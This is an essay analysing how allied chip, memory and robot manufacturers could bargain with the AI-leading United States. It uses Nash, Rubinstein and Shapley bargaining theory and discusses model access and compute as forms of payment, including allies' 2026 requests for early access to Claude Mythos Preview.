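# Bargaining between an AI-leading state and the allies that manufacture for it

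## Who has the AI and who has the factories

At the end of 2026, the United States leads the world in artificial intelligence but buys most of the machinery for it abroad. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processor in a typical AI data centre. A Taiwanese company makes the chip on Dutch machines, two South Korean companies make most of the memory that sits beside it, Japanese companies supply wafers and the tools that cut them, and another Taiwanese company assembles the server. So far the suppliers have mostly asked for money, but their governments could also ask for things such as guaranteed use of the best AI models or firmer military protection. It is unclear how much they could get, and whether they could keep it.

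The *AI leader* is the state whose companies or government have the most capable AI systems. A *host* is an ally or partner whose factories supply the leader's *buildout*. The buildout is the rapid construction of data centres, chip plants, power supply, robots and factories that advanced AI drives. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American technology companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI.

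Brookings also cites a rough measure of the American lead, a South Korean government tally of notable AI models from 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Such counts depend on which models are included. In the sample used by Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, Chinese developers released 79 models that year and American developers released 68. Neither count measures quality, which determines whether a model is a *frontier model*, one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

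Two feedback loops could make the buildout much faster. One is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* recounts the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could build a still better machine. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the loop would sustain itself if doubling the research effort, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubled the quality of the algorithms. Evidence from past research is inconclusive, but there is a good chance that it would.

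That loop could start on chips the leader already has, but an *industrial explosion*, in which AI and robots build more factories and robots and physical output grows faster and faster, would need existing factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, a leader that started a year late would have half the output it would otherwise have had, for as long as the growth lasted. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss doubling times as short as a week, and ask whether a state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win industrial dominance. All of this assumes AI and robots that can replace human labour almost everywhere. If it is even partly right, factories that exist at the start are worth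 far more than their current profits suggest.

### From chip design to server

The chain begins on the leader's side with Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. Akimitsu puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models, at about 86 per cent.

Manufacturers make chips by projecting circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. Most companies that pay to have chips made on these machines use a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung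 of South Korea was second with 5.9 per cent, and China's SMIC had 5.4 per cent (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026).

Those shares cover both old and new kinds of chip. For the most advanced chips, the usual figure for Taiwan is above 90 per cent, but the 92 per cent cited in Akimitsu comes from a 2021 publication, so it is best read as a rough guide. TSMC now also has plants in the United States, Japan and Germany, though Asia Times reports that it keeps its leading-edge production in Taiwan.

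An accelerator is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used regional export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Which firm leads matters less to Seoul than to Nvidia, because the two Korean firms together held 79 per cent of the market in mid-2025 and 83 per cent a year later.

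Ordinary memory is scarce as well. Revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, was almost five times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4 per cent. A Counterpoint analyst says in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) that customers now compete to secure supply rather than to get lower prices. Counterpoint expects most of the big new plants to open only in 2028.

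The next step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on a shared base. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the kind AI accelerators need. A customer who used another foundry to make the processor would probably still need TSMC to package it.

Lithography, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging are all *chokepoints*, stages of production with few suppliers and no quick substitute. Controlling a chokepoint gives leverage more because all later production stops without the input than because of the input's price.

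Akimitsu compares the stages on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on 2025 figures, 4,174. On mid-2026 shares, the HBM score falls to about 3,900 because Samsung has caught up. These HBM scores count the two Korean firms as separate sellers. For bargaining between states, it is more useful to count them as one, since a South Korean export ban would cover both, and the score is then about 7,200.

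Further upstream, Japan matters most. Its firms are strong in silicon wafers, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, and production equipment. DISCO has over 90 per cent of the market for machines that grind and cut wafers, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Wants the Full AI Stack. Canada Can Help*, and Shin-Etsu supplies a large share of the wafers. South Korea's memory makers depend on both. AMRO, a regional body that monitors East Asian economies, points out that earlier Japanese export restrictions exposed this dependence. Japan therefore has leverage over South Korea's chokepoint as well as its own. At the start of the supply chain, China, which is not an American ally, produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips.

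Server assembly, the last stage, looks the easiest to move. *Computex 2026* (Brown, 2026) reports that Taiwan assembled roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI servers in 2025. The largest assembler, Foxconn, has about 40 per cent of the market, according to TVBS. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company is aiming for half and has no free capacity until after 2028. The 90 per cent figure probably overstates the share assembled on the island, since Foxconn also builds AI servers in Mexico. Foxconn also plans a large expansion in the United States. An industry analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) expects Taiwan to keep the harder work, such as making the processor boards, while other capacity moves abroad.

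### The chain behind a robot factory

The largest producer of industrial robots, by contrast, is the AI leader's rival, China. Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States installed almost 38,500, Japan about 36,200 and South Korea 30,000. These figures count robots by where they are installed rather than where they are made, but Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 robots in their home market alone, which is nearly a third of the world total before counting any exports.

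Allied firms still have a place in the robot market. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese makers supply only 31 per cent of the robots in China's own car industry, where they face long-established European and Japanese competitors, including Japan's Fanuc and Yaskawa. The incumbents have little presence in newer types of robot. Chinese companies made most of the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025, and one of them, Unitree, has about 40 per cent of the world market for four-legged robots.

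The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for the force a joint needs. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) calculate that the current supply of planetary reducers would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if every reducer went into one, because the world makes about three million a year and each humanoid needs six. Japan also has incumbent reducer suppliers, but this is a weaker chokepoint than any in the chip supply chain, because reducers need no clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a large jump in demand.

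A new robot factory could take an estimated six to nine months to build in China, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. These estimates assume human managers and workers. Robots that build robots would shorten the times everywhere, but China would start from a larger base.

### Governments and the firms that own the plants

Companies own the chips made in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan's government owns only about 6 per cent of TSMC, through a development fund, and foreign investors own most of the rest. A host government that wants to demand something in return for chips therefore has to use its powers over private firms.

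Export licences are the allies' most direct form of control. In 2023 Japan restricted exports of key chipmaking equipment after the United States pressed it to limit sales to China (Park 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*). Investment screening works more slowly. Japanese law allows the government to block foreign purchases of shares in sensitive industries, and Taiwanese companies need official approval for large investments overseas, which gives Taipei some say over where TSMC builds.

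Subsidies and public services give a government less visible influence. South Korea's planned chip cluster at Yongin will need 15 to 16 gigawatts of electricity and has less than 2 gigawatts of local generation, so Samsung and SK Hynix depend on the state for the grid. Under agreements from August 2026, Yongin will not have its full supply until 2041. Governments also have emergency powers. In March 2020 South Korea banned most exports of face masks and made manufacturers sell 80 per cent of their output through public channels. This precedent shows that a market democracy can commandeer an industry when its government is frightened enough, although a similar order for memory chips would be a much bigger legal and diplomatic step.

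Most of these powers are better suited to blocking sales than to directing them. A ministry can refuse a licence, but it cannot so easily make a company ship to one customer, on terms the company would not have chosen, in exchange for something only the state wants. The companies often want something else. A memory maker sells for cash, and it earns nothing from guaranteed access to frontier models for Korean hospitals or the Korean army. It also has contracts to keep. Long-term agreements now cap the price on about half of all DRAM purchases by volume, according to a TrendForce estimate reported in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. A government that held back supply would be asking its own firms to break agreements with their best customers in their most profitable year ever.

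Business in China further divides firms from their governments. Japan's 2023 export controls were controversial in Tokyo because some officials and executives feared for equipment makers with many Chinese customers. Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly a third of their memory in China. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes that in September 2025 the US Commerce Department replaced those plants' standing authorisation with yearly licences. This gives Washington direct leverage over both companies, without going through the South Korean government. *Taiwan AI server supply chain expands China footprint* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwanese suppliers of server components are investing more in China, even though Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory.

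The location of chipmaking is another point of friction. François Chih-chung Wu, of Taiwan's foreign ministry, said in late 2025 that the most advanced chipmaking must stay in Taiwan. TSMC has large American customers who would like some of it closer to the United States.

### What the United States has promised each host

The United States has defense treaties with South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960) that commit it to act against an armed attack on territory under their control. The treaties say it will act in accordance with its constitutional processes, which leaves it some discretion. Tens of thousands of American troops are stationed in the two countries, which makes the commitment harder to abandon than the wording suggests. The United States has a comparable commitment to the Netherlands through NATO.

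Taiwan has no such treaty. It had one from 1954, but the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and the treaty lapsed at the start of 1980. Under an American statute, the Taiwan Relations Act, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but has no obligation to use it. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, a claim Taiwan's government rejects, and has never ruled out taking the island by force.

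Taiwan has the strongest industrial position of the hosts but the weakest formal protection, and this affects what each host could ask for. The United States already guarantees the defence of Japan and South Korea, so they would have to consider whether hard demands might put that guarantee in doubt. Taiwan has no guarantee to lose and would gain more from one than any other host. It also relies on the United States for most of its weapons, and those deliveries can slow down without anyone breaking a treaty.

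## How the gains from cooperation are divided

An AI leader and a host can both gain from a supply agreement but disagree about its terms, because many possible agreements would leave both better off than no agreement, and each side prefers a different one. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), economists thought for years that the result depended on a vague "bargaining ability" that they could not analyse. Bargaining theory now gives more definite answers, though they rest on strong assumptions. Most of these answers depend on what each side would have without a deal and how much it loses by waiting for one.

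### What each side has without a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash listed trade between two states among the cases his theory of bargaining should cover. He began with conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other possible agreement should be better for both sides. Two sides in identical positions should do equally well. Removing options that the two sides would not have chosen anyway should not change their choice.

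Only one rule meets all these conditions: the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. A side's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus its *fallback*, which is what it gets if the two reach no agreement. If the leader gets L and the host gets H, and their fallbacks are a and b, they maximise

(L − a) × (H − b)

When the two can pay each other in money, this becomes very simple. Each side gets its fallback, and they split the rest of the total, V, equally:

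L = a + (V − a − b)/2

H = b + (V − a − b)/2

Suppose the leader and the host can produce 100 together, while alone the leader would get 40 and the host 10. Cooperation creates a surplus of 50, so each side gets 25 on top of its fallback, leaving the leader with 65 and the host with 35. The product of their gains is 25 × 25 = 625, compared with 30 × 20 = 600 if the split were 70 to 30.

If the leader builds its own plants and its fallback rises to 70, the surplus falls to 20 and the split becomes 80 to 20. If instead the host finds other customers and its fallback rises from 10 to 25, the split is 57.5 to 42.5. Joint output is 100 in every case, so the host's share changes even though its factories are equally productive.

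The host's payoff can also be written as (V + b − a)/2, so a host gains as much from lowering the leader's fallback by one unit as from raising its own by one. A threat can therefore be valuable to the host even if carrying it out would hurt the host. For example, an export ban imposed after failed talks might lower the host's fallback by 5, to 5, and the leader's by 25, to 15. Threatening the ban would then raise the host's payoff from 35 to 45 without the ban taking place. The leader can also make threats, such as withdrawing military protection. If withdrawal would lower the host's fallback from 10 to minus 20 and leave the leader's unchanged, the host would get 20 instead of 35.

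Nash analysed threats in 1953, in a game where each side first commits itself to what it will do if talks fail. Binmore and colleagues stress that the commitment has to be real. Without a real commitment, the other side can easily ignore a threat that would hurt the side making it.

Governments can make their threats more believable by making it politically harder to back down. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes how governments make public statements before international talks to turn opinion at home against concessions. The side that would find it harder to back down then tends to get the better deal. Taiwan's public position that the most advanced chipmaking must stay on the island could work this way, whatever its original purpose. But if the two governments have made incompatible promises to their voters, they may fail to reach an agreement.

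The current price of a chokepoint input is a poor guide to what its supplier could demand. If the input makes up 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre, doubling its price raises the total cost by about 1 per cent. A buyer who cannot run the data centre without it would pay much more than double before giving up the project.

The examples so far assume that the parties can pay each other in money. Nash also worked through a case in which they cannot. Two people, Bill and Jack, swap belongings such as a book, a ball and a pen. Under the product rule, Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5. Bill hands over a ball that he values more than Jack does, because he has little else to offer. If they could use money, and valued it on the same scale, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would get 9. A host government that wants military protection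 or access to AI models has a similar problem. Those things are hard to divide into small amounts, and the most convenient form of compensation may be worth less to the host than what the leader gives up to provide it.

Nash also assumed that the parties were equally skilled and fully knew each other's preferences. The second assumption fits this case badly, because a leader is likely to know much more than its hosts about what its unreleased models can do, and so about what the chips are worth. A leader could gain by pretending that the chips are worth less than they are, and the hosts know this. Muthoo explains that such gaps can prevent or delay agreements that would benefit both sides. Strikes and wars are, in part, damaging ways of finding out which claims were true.

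### Who can afford to wait

Nash's rule leaves out the haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982 as alternating offers. The leader proposes a split, and the host either accepts it or waits a round and makes a counter-offer. They can go on for ever, but waiting makes any deal less valuable. Each round of delay multiplies its value to the leader by δ₁ and its value to the host by δ₂, both less than 1.

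Each side's best offer gives the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let x be the leader's share of the surplus when the leader makes the offer, and y the host's share when the host makes it. Then

1 − x = δ₂y

1 − y = δ₁x

and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If neither side believes threats that the other would not want to carry out, this is the only possible result, and the two agree on the first offer. The leader has a small advantage from going first, which disappears as the time between offers shrinks. Its share of the surplus then approaches

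r₂/(r₁ + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which delay reduces the deal's value to the leader and to the host. The more patient side gets more. With equal rates the surplus splits in half, as under Nash's rule. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established this link between the two theories.

In the earlier example with a surplus of 50, suppose each year of delay reduces the value of the surplus by 30 per cent for the leader and 10 per cent for the host. The leader then gets only a quarter of the surplus, and the overall split between leader and host moves from 65 and 35 to 52.5 and 47.5.

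The leader seems to be the more impatient side in an AI race. It has a rival close behind, and on Binder's figures a year's delay would halve its output during an industrial explosion.

Delay changes the split only if it reduces one side's gains by a larger proportion than the other's. If the host's payment is a share of the leader's future output, a year's delay that halves the output also halves the payment, so the two sides are equally impatient. Losing the race to China would probably hurt the United States more than it would hurt South Korea, though the comparison with Taiwan is less clear.

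Hosts also have reasons to settle quickly, since their companies would lose sales in their best year ever and the leader might use the time to find substitutes. Muthoo points out that a side can also prepare for a long dispute. Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before it took on the miners' union. A leader with a year's supply of memory could hold out in a similar way, as could a host government with enough money to compensate its chipmakers for lost sales. Large stockpiles seem unlikely while memory is this scarce, so my guess is that the hosts would have the advantage in a dispute lasting a few months, though that could easily reverse in one lasting years.

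These percentages are sensitive to how delay is modelled. If each side loses a fixed amount per month instead of a percentage, Binmore and colleagues show that the side that loses less gets practically the whole surplus, however small the difference. People may not accept such an unequal split. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which used bargainers with unequal discount factors, fairness and learning affected the results, and the best-fitting model included a bias toward refusing inequitable offers. Elected governments may well share that bias, since they have to defend the terms at home.

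Fear that an election, a war or a new technology will end the talks can also push the two sides to agree. If such events occur at a rate of λ per year, each side's bargaining weight is 1/(λ + r), where r is its own rate of loss from delay. With the earlier loss rates of 30 and 10 per cent, a λ of 50 per cent raises the leader's share of the surplus from 25 to about 43 per cent. When a breakdown is likely, patience matters less and each side's position afterwards matters more. Muthoo adds that the side more averse to risk gets less, which puts a host that fears invasion at a disadvantage.

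### Offers from elsewhere

An *outside option* is a deal with someone else that a party can take by leaving the negotiation for good. Unlike a fallback, it may have no effect on how the gains are divided.

In the earlier example, the leader gets 65 and the host 35. If the leader's rival offers the host 25 as an outside option, the split doesn't change, because the leader knows that the host won't give up 35 to get 25. If 25 were instead the host's fallback, its share would rise to 42.5. If the rival offers an outside option of 45, the host's threat to leave is believable and the leader has to match the offer, so the host gets 45 and the leader 55.

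The same applies to the leader. In the earlier example, a fallback of 70 gave the leader 80. If it could get that 70 only by leaving for another supplier, it would get 70 and the host 30. In Muthoo's everyday example, an employee who earns £65,001 cannot get a raise by showing the boss an outside offer of £65,000. If both sides have outside options better than what they would get from each other, they take those options instead of making a deal.

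A fallback differs from an outside option in that it brings in money while the dispute goes on. South Korean companies could keep selling memory for phones and cars during a stoppage of AI memory, so those sales are part of South Korea's fallback and immediately improve its terms. Leaving the American alliance for a Chinese one would be an outside option. The data centres the leader has already built would keep running during a dispute, so they count toward its fallback.

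This result depends on the rules of the negotiation. Binmore and colleagues derive it for talks in which a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to keep it. If a party can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, several outcomes are possible, and in some of them a threat to leave works even when the alternative is poor. They also mention a model by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that gives strikingly different results. Diplomacy is probably closer to the first kind of talks, since allies rarely cut each other off without a last conversation, but a host cannot be sure whether a weak Chinese offer would help it bargain.

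### Several hosts at once

A leader that needs memory from South Korea and packaging from Taiwan has to bargain with both. Rubinstein's model does not help much with this three-way bargain. Binmore and colleagues give an example with three bargainers in which any division can be a stable outcome, provided that a round of delay reduces the value by no more than half.

The *Shapley value* is another way to arrive at a single division of the gains. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Lloyd Shapley describes it as a party's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. If the parties join one at a time, each party's value is the amount it adds to the total when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

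Consider a case in which a leader and two hosts can gain 90 by cooperating, beyond what they would get without a deal. If both hosts are indispensable, there is no gain until all three have joined, so the last to join adds the full 90. Each party comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives its average contribution of 30.

If the hosts are interchangeable, the leader needs only one of them. The leader adds 90 whenever at least one host has already joined, which happens in four of the six orders, so it gets 60. A host adds 90 only if it joins second, just after the leader, which happens in one of the six orders, so each host gets 15.

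If the two hosts merge into a single bargainer, the negotiation has two parties that need each other, and each gets 45 in both cases. The table also includes a case in which each host supplies half of what the leader needs and each half is useful without the other.

| The two hosts are | Leader's share | Each host's share | Hosts' total if separate | Hosts' total if merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
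| both indispensable | 30 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| suppliers of half each | 45 | 22.5 | 45 | 45 |
| interchangeable | 60 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

Two interchangeable hosts gain by merging because the leader can no longer threaten to replace one with the other, but two indispensable hosts lose because their two vetoes become one. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a model of a firm and two groups of workers, where the groups form a joint union if they can replace each other and separate unions if the firm needs both. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, generalised the condition. A merger benefits the merging parties when the other players make them less complementary to each other, and harms them when the other players make them more complementary.

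On this measure, Seoul would gain from bargaining for Samsung and SK Hynix together if Nvidia needed only one of them. But at present neither could quickly replace the other's output. When two suppliers that look interchangeable are both running at full capacity, they are closer to the middle row of the table, where merging adds nothing. South Korea and Taiwan would reduce their combined share by bargaining jointly, because a leader needs their products together.

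Alternatives to one host can also benefit another. Suppose that without South Korea, the leader and Taiwan could still produce 30 of the 90 by using memory from the American firm Micron. South Korea's value falls from 30 to 20, while the leader's and Taiwan's each rise to 35. Taiwan gains because it remains indispensable with or without South Korea. The figure of 30 is invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it, so hosts have a reason to welcome substitutes for each other's products.

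The Shapley value assumes that everyone eventually cooperates and that the full 90 is available to share, but separate vetoes may shrink the total. Akimitsu cites Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies, each adding its own margin, produces less at a higher price than a single integrated firm would. If separate demands from two indispensable hosts cut the total from 90 to below 67.5, their two-thirds share would be worth less than the 45 they could get by merging.

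The Shapley value also leaves out the order in which the leader negotiates and any threat unrelated to supply, unless the analyst includes them in the numbers. It may also give interchangeable hosts too much. Binmore and colleagues compare it with the *core*, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by making its own deal. For one seller facing two identical buyers, the Shapley value gives the seller two-thirds and the core gives it everything. A leader with two interchangeable hosts is in the seller's position, because if either host received anything, the leader and the other host could exclude it and split its share.

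### Who profits when AI runs foreign factories

So far the host has sold to the leader's AI industry, but its factories will also buy AI from that industry, and the price of AI will then matter as much as the price of chips. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative, that these purchases could leave much of the gain outside the host country.

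Advanced AI can supply a great deal of thinking, but manufacturing also requires machines, raw materials and, at least at first, manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better robots. If a single American company sells the AI, it can charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but if several companies sell it, competition lowers the price and the German companies might keep most of the gain. In both cases, the manufacturing happens in Germany, and the next generation of robots starts out there.

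How the gains are divided depends heavily on competition between sellers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI adds 100 to the value of a plant's output and costs 10 to run, for a gain of 90. A sole seller that can name its price takes almost all of the gain. If the seller has to bargain with the plant on equal terms, each gets 45. If two sellers have equally good models, they undercut each other until the price is close to 10, and the plant keeps nearly 90.

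In a later plan for middle powers, Forethought splits the argument into two premises: AI companies capture only a minority of the surplus from AI, and most of that surplus arises outside the United States. Both must hold for a large share to reach other countries. In support of the first, Davidson notes that producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the benefits.

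AI companies currently compete with one another. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 for usage of frontier models in July 2026, well below the American threshold for high concentration, with no company above 19 per cent. The data come from one platform, OpenRouter, and usage there may differ a lot from what a factory would buy. Concentration is much higher by country. The index for developers of frontier models was about 5,500 in 2026, based on partial data, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. An intelligence explosion could put one company so far ahead that its competitors no longer matter.

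Even then, a sole seller could charge only for its advantage over the next best model. Suppose a freely available model adds 70 to the plant's output and also costs 10 to run. The plant can make 60 without the frontier seller, so the seller can take at most 30 of the 90. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 per cent of OpenRouter activity in July 2026. They protect German plants from American monopoly prices as long as they stay close to the frontier, but an American monopolist could charge more if the gap grows.

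A government can remove the competition between sellers without a merger by requiring a licence for every foreign sale and setting the terms. Davidson considers an outright ban and thinks it would cost American AI companies a great deal of revenue and risk driving customers to Chinese ones. That seems right, but less crude options, such as an export tax or a licence fee, would let the sales continue and move part of the gain to the American government. The possibility of such controls seems to be the weakest point in the argument, since competition between sellers would no longer guarantee a low price. It also gives hosts an interest in American domestic politics. Forethought expects them to favour a free market in the United States because they will want several companies competing to sell them cheap AI.

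An ally's factories must also be scarce for it to keep much of the gain. If a hundred plants can make the same robot and all use the same AI, they compete, prices fall, and the gain goes to whoever buys the robots. Memory makers are in a much better position because their buyers have no other suppliers. Davidson's list of things that AI needs also includes the know-how of human experts, which better AI might replace. Once robots can build factories quickly, existing factories lose much of their scarcity value, so the division of gains could change a good deal over time.

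Finally, foreigners can own the factories. Davidson asks whether American companies could gradually buy most of the world's physical capital and so own both the AI and the plants. They would capture the gain only if they bought before the owners expected the AI boom, because owners who expect it will ask for a price that includes the future profits. Investment screening like Japan's could block some purchases, but foreign investors already own most of TSMC, so a large part of any windfall there would leave Taiwan as dividends. The host state would still have the jobs, and it could tax the profits and refuse export licences.

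## Model access and compute as payment for production

A host government could ask for AI as part of the payment for what its factories supply. *Model access* is the right to use a frontier model under stated terms, which cover quality, price, permitted uses and protection against withdrawal. *Compute* is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. The leader has more of both than anyone else, so it seems able to share them easily. Their value to the host depends mostly on the terms, especially how quickly the leader could withdraw them.

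| What the host gets | Value to the host | Cost or risk to the leader | How fast the leader could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | High, but already on sale | Almost none, since it earns revenue | Within hours |
| Early use, before public release | A head start of some months | Leaks and misuse | Within hours |
| Use by the host's armed forces | Possibly very high in a war | Lost secrets, and a part in operations it did not choose | Within hours, if the developer hosts the model |
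| A model run in data centres on the host's soil | Data stay in the country | Theft of the model | Within hours if the developer runs the site, more slowly if the host does |
| The model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Use without further permission | Permanent loss of control | Never, but the model ages |
| Chips bought | Capacity the host owns | Fewer chips at home | Not after delivery, though replacements could stop |
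| Chips reserved | A place in the queue | Less freedom to redirect supply | At any time before delivery |
| Data centres under the host's jurisdiction | Legal power over who uses them | Part of the buildout sits under foreign law | Slowly, by refusing new chips and support |

### Kinds of model access

A host that wants more ordinary use of AI models can buy it, and the price is too low to justify a bargain over chips. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, priced its newest models at $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to Fortune (2026). At that price, a trillion tokens of output cost $50 million, while Samsung and SK Hynix sold an estimated $16.3 billion of high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter.

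Buyers who pay the list price get no assurance that the service will continue. *Import Imperatives*, Leicht's essay on how middle powers should buy AI, separates three risks. The developer could raise its prices or stop offering the full-strength model. It could cut supply to use the same computers for customers at home or for training the next model. Or its government could end access. Competition between developers protects a host against the first risk, but much less against a general shortage or an order from the leader's government. A host also can't stockpile a year's supply of AI the way Britain's Coal Board stockpiled coal.

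Early access to a new model loses its value once others have a model as good, even if nobody withdraws the access. It matters most in cybersecurity, where a bank can use the model to find and repair flaws in its software before attackers have a comparable one.

An army would need different terms than a bank would. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse, and a defence ministry is unlikely to accept that for its war plans. The ministry would also be unwise to depend in a crisis on a system that another government can switch off. The AI-leading state has its own worries about military use. ChangHee Kim, in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, notes that a South Korean engineer who repeatedly called a target-detection function on a model in an American data centre could gain real military capability. No document or machine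 would cross a border, and current export rules don't clearly cover the case.

Running the model in the host's country only partly solves this. Hanwha Solutions, a Korean energy and materials company, uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service under rules that keep its data in the region. But American companies still operate the service, and they have to obey American orders wherever the computers are. A government could ask for a sealed installation run by its own staff, but the developer would have to keep a copy of the weights abroad, where a rival's spies might steal it more easily.

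The leader can end every kind of access except possession of the weights. Developers have the most reason to refuse this kind, since one leak would give the model to everyone. An ally with the weights could still fall behind, because it would need the leader's consent again for the next model. A sensible compromise might be to give the ally the weights of an older model as insurance and hosted use of the newest one.

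### Chips, reservations and data centres

Compute gives a host a choice of models, because the same chips can run an American model, a Chinese one that anyone can download, or one the host has trained itself.

The number of chips is a poor measure of what the host has received. Kim proposes counting compute by use over time, and gives the example of two organisations that each have 100 identical graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI. If one runs them for two days and the other runs them almost daily for six months, the second gets roughly 90 times as much computation. A promise of chips is therefore incomplete unless it includes the electricity to run them and a right to use them for training.

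When chips are scarce, a reservation can be worth more than a purchase because it determines who gets the next generation of chips first. But a reservation is easier to break, since the supplier can blame a delay on production problems.

Kim reports that in March 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted rules that would require a licence for almost every export of AI chips. The rules would allow transfers of more than 200,000 chips only if the receiving country agreed to build AI data centres in the United States. A host that supplied the memory would then have to invest in US data centres as well as pay for the finished chips. Its government could reasonably ask for an exemption because the country produces a key part of the chip, and the leader could grant one without giving up any hardware.

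### From Mythos Preview to the June directive

In 2026 the United States gave allies early use of a frontier model and then abruptly withdrew it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software that attackers could also have used it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company first gave the model to roughly 50 organisations under a defensive programme, Project Glasswing, and that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

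Japan sought access to Claude Mythos through its finance ministry. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, had dinner with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 May and met him again the next morning. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), Katayama argued that allies should respond to the new cyber threats together, and Bessent agreed. Adnkronos' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Japan's three largest banks also met American officials that day, who said they would look favourably on the banks' request for access. Ten days later, Katayama announced that Bessent had promised access for the Japanese government and Japanese companies within two weeks, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026).

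South Korea dealt with Anthropic directly. At a meeting announced on 11 May, the country's science ministry asked the company to share information about software vulnerabilities and to work with Korean firms. The ministry was still considering whether to join Glasswing, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues*.

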